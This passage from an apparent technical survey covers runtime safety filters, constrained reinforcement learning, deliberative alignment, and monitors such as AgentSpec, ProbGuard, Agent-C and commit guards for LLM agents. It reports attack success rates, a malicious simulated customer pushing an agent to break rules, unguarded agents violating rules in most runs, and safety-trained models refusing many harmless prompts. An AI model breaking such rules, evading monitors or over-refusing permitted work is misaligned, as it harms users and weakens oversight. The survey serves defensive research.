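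Even a fast solver needs up-to-date information about the surroundings, which can take much longer to obtain. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports timings for a safety filter on robots controlled by a large model that turns images and instructions into movements. The barrier check takes 2.0 ms on the CPU, with a 99th percentile of 2.2 ms, while one call to the controller takes 177 ms on the integrated graphics processor. Detecting objects takes 458 ms, and naming the hazards among them takes 1,146 ms. The system does both only when it resets, and between resets it tracks movement with a method that takes 3.1 ms.

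Preparing the filter's input can also take up most of the computation time. *CSF* (2026) filters the output of models that generate movements for humanoid robots, and a complete filter call takes 0.3 to 1.2 ms on an RTX 4090. With one of these models, however, the filter has to construct a reference movement at each generation step. This raised the time to generate a four-second movement from 1.61 s to 7.60 s, of which the quadratic program took only 0.14 s.

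### The performance cost of a conservative filter

A filter that runs in microseconds can still slow a machine down. In the wall example, a robot that requests 3 m/s would cover the stretch from 4 m to 1 m in 1 s without a filter. With α = 0.5, the filter holds the robot at the speed limit all the way, and the same stretch takes ln(4)/0.5 = 2.8 s. With α = 2, the computation is identical, but the filter first intervenes 1.5 m from the wall and the robot takes 1.04 s.

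A filter that intervenes later makes more abrupt corrections, so later intervention isn't always better. In the method of Wabersich and colleagues, the engineer sets the share of the margin that the machine may use up in one cycle. At 100%, the filter acts only to stop the machine from crossing the boundary. At 20%, it corrects the motor earlier and more smoothly, which helps if measurements are noisy or the motor responds slowly.

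Performance also depends on how the filter measures the size of a correction. Morton and Pavone show that the smallest change to an arm's joint movements can push its hand well away from where the task needs it. If the filter measures only the hand's deviation, the rest of the arm may move unnecessarily. Their filter penalises both kinds of deviation, so the arm can stay safe with less disruption to its task.

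How often a filter intervenes depends on what the controller proposes. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to steer a real car out of its corridor. The filter, which ran on an RTX 4070 Ti SUPER in the car, changed 84.1% of the commands while the car was moving, and near the edge it often steered in the direction opposite to the driver's. A controller that accounts for the constraint can avoid many such conflicts.

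*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests this idea by putting the safety condition inside the planner, which can then choose a different route instead of having its commands corrected one by one. The test used a real robot arm with seven joints and a desktop computer with a Ryzen 9 8940HX and an RTX 5070, and the solver had at most 40 ms. With the combined planner, the arm stayed safe in 80% of runs, compared with 40% when a separate filter corrected the planner's commands and 30% with the planner alone. The remaining failures show that the combined planner did not provide a hard safety guarantee on the real arm.

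## Training an agent to follow constraints itself

A developer can train an agent's policy so that it rarely proposes a forbidden action, instead of testing its actions from outside with a shield or safety filter. Most of the computation then takes place before deployment, and the agent needs no separate check at run time. However, a language model may still generate tokens to reason about its rules.

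Training also works when nobody can write down a model of the environment, as with a coding agent that can run any command. Krasowski and colleagues call this the main advantage of soft-constraint methods, since the agent learns from experience which actions are penalized. But the developer gives up the guarantee of safety. The agent may take any action early in training, and although it usually becomes safer, there is no proof that it will behave safely in situations it hasn't encountered.

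### Rewards, costs and the multiplier

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action earns a reward and also has a cost, which is zero if the action breaks no rule. The agent needs the policy that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*

where E is the average over many runs and *d* is the limit. The Lagrangian method combines the two quantities into a single score:

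E[total reward] − λ · (E[total cost] − *d*)

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier λ and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured average cost − *d*))

The developer chooses the step size η, a positive number. The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes λ as a learned price of violation.

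Suppose the booking assistant may issue at most 0.4 goodwill vouchers per conversation on average. Every customer has a complaint, of which 20% are serious, 40% moderate and 40% minor. A voucher adds 8, 3.5 or 1 points of reward respectively. Each voucher counts as a cost of 1, so the best policy for a given λ issues one whenever the reward exceeds λ. With η = 5 and a policy that adapts fully between updates, training proceeds as follows:

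| λ | Complaints that earn a voucher | Vouchers per conversation | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 1.0 | 0 + 5 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 3 |
| 3 | Serious and moderate | 0.6 | 3 + 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 4 |
| 4 | Serious only | 0.2 | 4 + 5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 3 |

From here λ alternates between 3 and 4. The two policies average exactly 0.4 vouchers, but a developer who stops training at the wrong moment deploys an assistant that issues 50% more vouchers than the limit allows. Training never produces the best policy, which gives vouchers for all serious complaints and half of the moderate ones. A smaller step doesn't help much. With η = 1, the assistant needs 14 updates instead of two to first get below the limit.

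Real training oscillates for other reasons too. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain that early cost estimates are often wrong. The multiplier follows these errors, and the policy shifts with it. Their remedy adds a quadratic penalty around the limit, which smooths the problem without changing its best solution. An older remedy, which the textbook credits to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, borrows from control engineering by making the multiplier respond to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated excess.

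### Why an average does not protect a single run

Even a perfectly trained policy satisfies the constraint only on average. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports tests on Safety MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots whose cost depends on their velocity, with a cost limit of 25. A robot with a cost of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 250 in the tenth would meet this limit. Meeting a limit on average may be acceptable for vouchers, but an assistant that usually verifies customers still breaks a hard constraint if it occasionally changes a stranger's reservation.

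A limit of zero would in principle rule out every violation, because costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if every cost is zero. But training can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs. After 1,000 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Some researchers replace the single multiplier with one for each state, so that many harmless states can't offset a dangerous one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to supply these multipliers, so the protection depends on how well the network has learned them.

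### Samples and training time

In theory, an agent needs almost no extra experience to learn under a constraint that tolerates small violations. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyzes how many samples an agent needs to come within ε of the best reward in tasks with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps. If the policy may slightly exceed the limit on average cost, the number grows as *SAH*³/ε², the same rate as with no constraint. If the policy must stay within the limit, the number grows as *SAH*⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how far below the limit the safest policy can stay.

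The strict version therefore needs about *H*²/ζ² times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a task of 20 steps, that is 100 times as many if the safest policy stays 2 units below the limit, and 400 times if it stays 1 unit below. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proved for a closely related setting that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

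In practice, the software also has to learn a second value function, which predicts future cost, and the developer has to tune the updates. One run in the Safety MuJoCo experiments took about 4 CPU-hours. For one algorithm, the researchers searched over seven step sizes. Trying each with five random seeds would take about 140 CPU-hours per task. The study gives no times for unconstrained training, so these figures don't show how much of the computation is due to the constraint.

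*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares the constrained versions of two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO-Lagrangian updates its policy more steadily but needs more samples, while SAC-Lagrangian needs fewer samples but produces biased value estimates.

### Teaching a language model the text of its rules

For language models, a developer can train on the rules themselves. Older methods used written rules only to label answers as good or bad, which left the model to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text directly:

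1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant rules in the prompt and collect the model's answers, including reasoning that refers to the rules.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts, then fine-tune the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model that can see the rules.

After the third step, the model can recall a rule that is no longer in its prompt. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models and found that o1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. The alternative, including the whole rulebook in every prompt, can add considerable delay, and the model may still overlook a rule (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*).

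Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on six small open models, using reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. They often answered a harmful request on one attempt but handled it safely on most of eight attempts. The researchers therefore generated eight answers and chose the one whose internal representation differed most from the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks but required generating eight answers for every request.

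Trained-in rules are also slow to change. An airline that revises its baggage allowance would have to retrain its assistant, so rules that change often may be better left in the prompt, where the model can reason about them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, measured what such reasoning costs. They gave models about 20 rules for each of five uses, such as travel planning and children's stories. Their own method, Align3, has the model first plan a helpful answer, then check the safety rules, and finally review all the rules. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

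| Method | Tokens per answer | Answers that break no safety rule | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 946 | 64.3% | 51.0 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 1,550 | 70.0% | 57.3 |
| Longer reasoning | 1,837 | 70.1% | 57.3 |
| Align3 | 1,832 | 76.4% | 62.9 |
| Best of 15 answers, no reasoning | 14,231 | 64.2% | 53.2 |
| 15 rounds of revision, no reasoning | 37,626 | 67.2% | 58.0 |

An answer that breaks a safety rule scores zero overall. Other answers score between 30 and 100, depending on how many of the remaining rules they follow. Align3 and the longer reasoning use almost the same number of tokens, so the improvement comes from directing the model to the rules, and extra length alone does not help. Even with Align3, almost a quarter of the answers break a safety rule.

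### How long the reasoning takes

In the simulated medical conversations in *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), Qwen3 models were most accurate with around 400 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about 4 s. At that rate, about 100 tokens per second, Align3 would take roughly 9 s longer than answering without reasoning and 3 s longer than ordinary reasoning.

Only part of this reasoning concerns the rules. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that a small Qwen model spent on safety. Average reasoning length rose from 371 tokens for the simplest attacks to 1,096 for the most complex, while the share spent on safety when the model refused fell from 55% to 25%. Multiplying the shares by the average lengths gives roughly 200 to 300 safety tokens per request across all their tests, or two to three seconds. If the booking assistant spent 250 tokens on its rules before each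 of 20 calls, the run would take 50 s longer, compared with the 24 s added by the separate judge model in the earlier example.

In emergencies, such a delay can be dangerous. In *MortalMATH* (2026), which tests models on maths questions from users who describe an emergency, such as a failed parachute, reasoning models often took 10 to 15 s to answer. Faster hardware would shorten the delay. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a chip design for language models, gives 57 ms for a reasoning turn that takes seconds on a graphics processor.

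It is less clear that reasoning leads to better safety decisions. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models. A simple classifier given a model's internal state at the first reasoning token could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. Different continuations of the same first fifth of the reasoning nearly always led to the same decision. Switching reasoning on left the decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and it did not make any model both refuse more harmful requests and accept more harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on three DeepSeek-R1 models succeeded least often with reasoning switched off.

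In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, reasoning helped Qwen3-14B follow both the safety rules and the other rules. This is probably because their models had to apply unfamiliar rules from the prompt, while Ri and colleagues tested general refusal habits that the models had already learned. An airline's rulebook is more like the unfamiliar rules in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### The dispute over the safety tax

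Safety training may also make a model worse at its job. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned three models with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The responses in one dataset, DirectRefusal, contained a short fixed thought and a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed by the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

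| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% / 60.4% | 35.4% / 0.8% | 51.5% / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% / 50.7% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 54.5% / 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% / 29.5% | 34.8% / 1.2% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's average score across GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, a drop of 30.9 points. The underlying model had scored higher, at 40.8%, before reasoning training. Training with SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 processors. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

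Later work attributes much of the loss to the training data. DeepSeek's model lost only one point with SafeChain, whose reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected the two facts were connected. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained each model on answers sampled from it during training. This balanced safety and reasoning better than training on answers from an outside teacher or answers the model had generated beforehand. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can reduce ability.

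Safety training may also shorten a model's reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B used an average of 7,554 tokens on GPQA questions before training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples, and 3,449 afterward. A model that stops reasoning early may score lower even if it could still solve the problem.

Sun and colleagues changed the training algorithm instead. At each step, it computes one gradient for safety, *g*_s, and one for reasoning, *g*_r. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

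*g*_s − (min(0, *g*_s · *g*_r) / ‖*g*_r‖²) *g*_r

For example, if *g*_s = (3, −1) and *g*_r = (0, 2), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell by 0.7 points, from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The other safety methods in the comparison lowered the same model's test average by 2 to 6 points. The test average of a 14-billion-parameter model rose by 0.5 points, which is less than one extra correct answer on the 30-question AIME test would add.

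These results contradict the claim that safety training must cause a large loss. Avoiding the loss still takes extra data and computation, because the method needs reasoning data, a second gradient and a separate model to grade answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

### Lost ability and extra refusals

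After safety training, a model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful because it refuses too much. The booking assistant has lost ability if it now miscalculates a baggage allowance, but if it can do the calculation and declines a permitted request, its false positive rate has risen. Mathematics tests mostly detect the loss of ability.

After safety training, the version of Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model with almost no loss in reasoning refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, up from 4.7% before. The prompts came from tests that use harmless requests resembling harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the refusal rate on these prompts to 22.3%, while the average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

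Ri and colleagues found similar trade-offs with other methods. ThinkSafe reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 6.0% to 44.6%. Training GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1 had the opposite effect, lowering wrongful refusals from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7%.

### Training and external checks together

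Training can cover rules that nobody has formalised, but some violations remain. An external monitor can enforce a precise rule without exception, although it adds delay each time it blocks an action. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks three reasoning models as the safest of 32 but still calls for safeguards around deployed models, partly because some services let users set how the model's answer begins.

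A check can also supply the training signal. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, penalising the agent whenever the safety function intervened improved its performance.

Training helps the booking assistant mainly by reducing recoveries. In the earlier example, the monitor blocked two of 20 calls, and the recoveries took 30 s. If training reduced blocks from one call in ten to one in 100, the expected recovery time would fall to 3 s. The monitor would still stop the remaining violations, and its checks would take 0.06 s. But if the assistant also spent 50 s reasoning about its rules, it would lose more time than the training saved. It is therefore faster to let the monitor enforce the identity rule and have the assistant reason only about questions that simple code can't settle, such as whether a customer's message amounts to consent.

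## Rule engines and constrained generation for LLM agents

To enforce the booking assistant's identity rule, a monitor has to intercept each tool call before it runs. Developers often use a rule engine for this, a program that stores a list of rules, compares every proposed call with them and carries out a fixed response when one applies. They can change a rule without retraining the model.

### One tool call through AgentSpec

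*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small rule language and an engine that runs it inside LangChain, a popular library for building LLM agents. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), predicates (true-or-false tests) and an enforcement (the response if every test is true).

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and a rule requires confirmation for transfers to anyone outside the family:

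1. Trigger: the model proposes a call to the transfer tool. The engine intercepts the LangChain function that would execute the call and finds a rule for this tool.
2. Predicate: a short Python function tests whether the recipient is outside the family.
3. Enforcement: if Bob is the user's son, the test is false and the transfer goes ahead. If Bob is a new colleague, the agent pauses and asks the user, who approves the transfer or stops it.

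A rule can also stop the run, execute a prepared action, or send the model the rule it broke so that it can propose something else. The engine can apply rules before a tool call, after the tool returns its result, and when the agent signals that the task is finished.

The engine needs to load each rule only once, which takes 1.42 ms on average. Evaluating the predicates takes 2.83 ms for agents that write and run code and 1.11 ms for embodied agents, which control a robot in a household. Runs took 25.4 s and 9.82 s on average, respectively, so in both cases one evaluation takes about 0.01% of a run, and 100 evaluations would add about 1%.

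These figures exclude the time spent on enforcement. Stopping a run takes almost no time, but asking the user takes as long as the user needs to answer, and having the model try again takes at least one more model call. A 30 s wait for the user is about 10,000 times as long as the evaluation that caused it. Some pauses are unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues gave a code agent 750 risky instructions, their rules flagged 333 programs for inspection, and the researchers let 58 of them run because they were harmless.

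The predicates are fast partly because they are simple. To detect a program that displays content from an untrusted website, the engine searches the program's text for an address outside an approved list and a command that outputs data. It doesn't trace whether the output comes from that address. One household rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. That rule alone covers 96 of the 250 risky cases in the test. With all 12 household rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

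A predicate also needs access to the right facts. Kamath and colleagues wrote AgentSpec rules for the retail and airline domains of τ-bench and tested them with the open model Qwen3-32B. The share of retail runs without a violation rose from 37.7% to 84.1%. The remaining violations show that a fast and predictable engine can still have a high false negative rate. Kamath and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the rule language, which cannot refer to data held by the tools, such as the payment method on an order. However, they were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better rules.

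### Predicting violations from past runs

Some violations build up over several harmless steps. Suppose a household robot may not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving to fetch a parcel breaks no rule, and once ten minutes have passed, it is too late to prevent the violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the danger earlier, from records of what the agent usually does.

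The software first reduces each moment of a recorded run to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. The software then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one:

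P(*s*′ | *s*) = (*n*(*s*, *s*′) + 1) / (*n*(*s*) + *k*(*s*))

Here *n*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of recorded moves from *s* to *s*′, *n*(*s*) is the total number of recorded moves from *s*, and *k*(*s*) is the number of different moves possible from *s*. The added 1 keeps the probability of a rare move above zero even if the move never appears in the records. If the records contain 30 moves from a state with three possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

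From the chain, the software calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. Suppose that while the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, the robot finishes and switches the stove off with probability 0.7, stays with probability 0.2 and leaves with probability 0.1. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the rule. If *x* is the probability of staying safe from inside the kitchen and *y* the probability from outside, then

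*x* = 0.7 + 0.2*x* + 0.1*y* and *y* = 0.6*x*

which gives *x* = 0.95 and *y* = 0.57. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. With 0.96, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on, although the robot would cook safely 95% of the time.

ProbGuard estimates risk from records of the agent's past behavior, whereas probabilistic shields use the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. ProbGuard therefore needs no model of what each action does. But if the operator replaces the language model, the agent's behavior may change, and ProbGuard needs new records.

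Calculating the probability takes 430 ms per decision. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, the researchers calculate it in advance for every state and store the results. This cuts the overhead to 5–8 ms for the smallest models, 28 ms for 16 states and less than 50 ms for 32. Each additional fact can double the number of states, so 32 states correspond to only five facts. In a driving simulator, each check took 101 ms on average, about as long as one cycle of the driving software. The researchers consider this acceptable if the monitor runs only once every ten cycles or so.

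The threshold and the response to an alarm had a much larger effect on household tasks than the computation did:

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

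At the strictest setting, stopping the run prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour, but at least 87% of runs end safely without finishing the task. A warning that the software adds to the model's prompt works better on both measures than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. But the agent can ignore a warning, and 14.1% of runs were still unsafe, so warnings alone can't enforce a hard constraint.

In the driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, and its average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 s before the violation, depending on the scenario. The longest average warning, 38.66 s, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. Because those alarms don't distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones, the warning times at 0.3 are the relevant ones.

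The researchers learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. They would have needed at least 185 runs for a formal guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. That guarantee would cover only errors from limited data. If the chosen facts leave out something that affects what the agent does next, more runs will not correct the estimate.

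### Masking tokens while the model writes

A rule engine checks a call after the model has written it, so every refusal wastes the tokens in that call. Constrained generation acts earlier. Before the model picks each token, software removes every option that could not lead to a permitted output. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *m*(*t*) is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the rest, the new probability is

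*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*)*m*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*)*m*(*u*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in the vocabulary. If `cancel_reservation` is the only tool whose name begins with "cancel", then after "cancel" the mask leaves only tokens that continue this name. The model cannot invent a tool or forget a closing bracket.

Constrained generation adds computation because the software must find the permitted tokens at every step. For simple patterns, these tokens depend only on the state of an automaton, so the software can prepare one mask per state in advance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one bit for each, a mask takes 12.5 kilobytes. JSON, the usual format for tool calls, allows nested brackets, so the software must also track which brackets are open and can't prepare every mask beforehand.

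Masking can also change which permitted answer is most likely. Suppose the booking assistant may refund a fare only to the original credit card or to an existing gift card, but the customer has asked for the money on a new credit card. The model starts its answer with "credit" 60% of the time and with "gift" 40% of the time. After "credit", it names the new card 99% of the time and the original one 1% of the time. After "gift", it names the existing gift card 90% of the time. Without the mask, the model would therefore choose the existing gift card 36% of the time and the original credit card 0.6% of the time. The mask does not change the probabilities of the two first tokens, because both can lead to a permitted answer. But after "credit", it forces the model to name the original card, so the masked model chooses that card 60% of the time.

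### Agent-C and rules about order

A mask for JSON ensures that a call has the right form, but a well-formed call can still change a stranger's reservation. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, combines masking with a test of rules about order and data. For each tool call it proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool under a mask.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, the software deletes that argument and the model tries again.
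3. When the call is complete, the software reads the facts that the rules refer to, such as who owns the order.
4. It adds the call to the record of the run and asks a logic solver whether any continuation of this record could satisfy all the rules.
5. If the answer is yes, the call runs. Otherwise the software deletes it and the model writes another. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message.

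The rules apply to whole calls, and only the format and type constraints apply to smaller parts. Backtracking means deleting a rejected part and continuing from there. It saves tokens because the model doesn't have to reread the whole prompt or rewrite the acceptable parts.

The solver's test is more permissive than a shield. When a cancellation needs a supervisor's approval, a shield stops the agent from asking the customer to confirm until the approval arrives. The solver lets the agent ask, because the approval might still come. If it never does, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules, but their proof does not cover runs that end in error.

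In the developers' tests, Agent-C reached 100% conformance with every model, including on tasks where a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break a rule. This result depends on what goes into the record. The developers added a tool that the agent calls to record the customer's explicit yes. The solver can confirm that the agent called this tool before changing a booking, but not that the customer agreed.

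There is mixed evidence on how masking affects the quality of the agent's work. Kamath and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare masking and backtracking with a simpler version that applies the same rules but restarts each rejected call from the prompt.

| Domain and method | Safe success rate | Input tokens | Output tokens | Rejected output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, masking and backtracking | 42.1% | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
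| Retail, starting again | 36.5% | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
| Airline, masking and backtracking | 39.3% | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline, starting again | 36.7% | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

The token counts are averages per call to the agent. Nearly all of the reduction in output tokens comes from rejecting fewer tokens. The agent also completed more tasks correctly with masking and backtracking. However, both versions enforce the rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

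With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C had a lower safe success rate than AgentSpec on airline tasks (35.8% compared with 38.7%), but a much higher one on retail tasks (53.3% compared with 37.4%). Agent-C also improved results without masking. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the researchers had to use the version that starts again instead of masking tokens. The safe success rate on retail tasks still rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

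### A millisecond check and a longer run

Kamath and colleagues also measured whole runs with Qwen3-32B, and included DynaGuard, a judge model with 8 billion parameters, in the comparison. The safe success rate in the table covers the 165 ordinary tasks in both domains. The last column shows the time of an ordinary run divided by that rate.

| Guard | Ordinary run | Run with a malicious customer | GPU memory, ordinary run | Safe success rate | Time per safe success |
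|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 s | 28 s | 67.7 GB | 23% | 1,450 s |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 25 s | 67.7 GB | 38% | 1,080 s |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 50 s | 69.7 GB | 48% | 1,000 s |
| DynaGuard | 494 s | 44 s | 81.4 GB | 12% | 4,180 s |

An ordinary run took 76 s (23%) longer with AgentSpec than without a guard. At 2.83 ms per evaluation, the engine would have had to evaluate its predicates about 27,000 times to take 76 s. The 2.83 ms figure comes from tests with different rules, but no plausible difference in the rules would make predicate evaluation account for the added time.

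The extra time could come from recoveries. At the 15 s per recovery assumed for the booking assistant, five refusals per run would account for it. It could also come from completing required steps, such as the identity check, that an unguarded agent can skip. Without a guard, the model broke a rule in more than 60% of ordinary runs. The comparison gives only average times for whole runs, not the number of refusals or conversation turns, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes. With malicious customers, runs with AgentSpec were about 10% shorter than runs without a guard, so the engine doesn't simply add a fixed delay to each call.

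The unguarded agent has shorter runs on average, but it completes so few tasks within the rules that AgentSpec and Agent-C both take less time per safe success.

Dantas and colleagues list the overhead of both Agent-C and ProbGuard as "not quantified" and write that none of the studies they surveyed reports the effect on total task time. Both statements are wrong for the current versions of the two papers. The Agent-C paper already included run times before the survey's search in May 2026, so a later revision does not explain that omission. For ProbGuard, the survey may have relied on an earlier version titled *Pro2Guard*. The survey also gives ProbGuard's completion rate with warnings as 80.4%, but that figure is a share of what the unmonitored agent completed. The actual rate was 47.7%.

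As the survey points out, the field lacks a common measure. The AgentSpec paper reports time per evaluation, the ProbGuard paper reports time per decision, and the Agent-C paper reports time per run. Converting between them would require knowing the number of checks and refusals in each run.

### When the data change after the check

A call that passes a check can become unsafe before it runs. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other program changes the tools' data in the meantime, but in a real booking system, customers, employees and other agents change the same records. The risk grows with the delay between check and execution, so waiting for a person's approval can make an earlier check unreliable. Besanson recommends that developers specify how old an observation may be before the agent treats it as stale. An age limit is easy to test, but it does not detect changes made since a recent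 observation.

A commit guard closes the gap by making the database test a condition at the moment it writes. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three such conditions on 16 operations, such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. In one example, an agent wants to release a copy of a dataset that has passed validation. Before it does so, another program changes something:

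| Condition tested at the write | Validation now fails | Someone updates an audit field | Someone adds an unrelated note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | Block | Block | Block |
| This record's version number is the same | Block | Block | Allow |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | Block | Allow | Allow |

Only the first change makes the release unsafe. The guard that tests the facts therefore gives the correct result in all three cases, while the other two guards block harmless work.

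The researchers first timed the changes to fall between the check and the write. When the software checked the data and then wrote in a separate step, every harmful change led to an unsafe write, just as it did with no check. All three guards prevented these writes. After 1,600 harmless changes, the system-wide guard blocked the agent every time, the version guard 80% of the time, and the fact guard never. The median time was 0.10 ms for the version guard and 0.19 ms for the more precise fact guard.

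A separate check was much less dangerous when the data changed at random times. In the busiest test, agents paused for 0.3 s between reading the data and writing, and up to 66% of unguarded writes were unsafe. When the software checked the data again just before writing, at most 0.2% were unsafe. A late check may therefore be enough for soft constraints, but a hard constraint needs the check inside the write itself.

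The version guard can fail if the language model supplies the version number. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, and 14.7% of all decisions with this model ended in an unsafe write. No unsafe writes occurred when the software recorded the number itself.

The fact guard protects only against changes its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it, and the guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three because it reacts to any change in the record, but it missed the other two because the relevant data were in a different table. In one of these, a file had become unsafe to delete because another job now depended on it. Adding a test for such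 dependencies did not help if the other job registered its dependency at the same moment. The researchers solved this by making both programs wait for the same lock, which raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 ms.

A rule engine that runs as a separate service has a similar gap, because the database cannot include the engine's decision in its test. When Zheng and colleagues checked permissions in a separate service and forced changes to occur in that gap, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe. With random timing, the share was at most 0.5%. They suggest that the service issue a token for its decision and that the database validate the token as part of the write.

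The wording of a commit guard's refusal affects whether a model retries the blocked action. The researchers blocked four small models after a harmful change, when no retry could be safe. The models tried the same action again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown data that might be out of date. With current data, this fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also explained that a condition for the action no longer held, and to 1.6% when the message named the condition. The guard would have blocked these retries too, but each one uses another model call.

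## Judge models, probes and cascades

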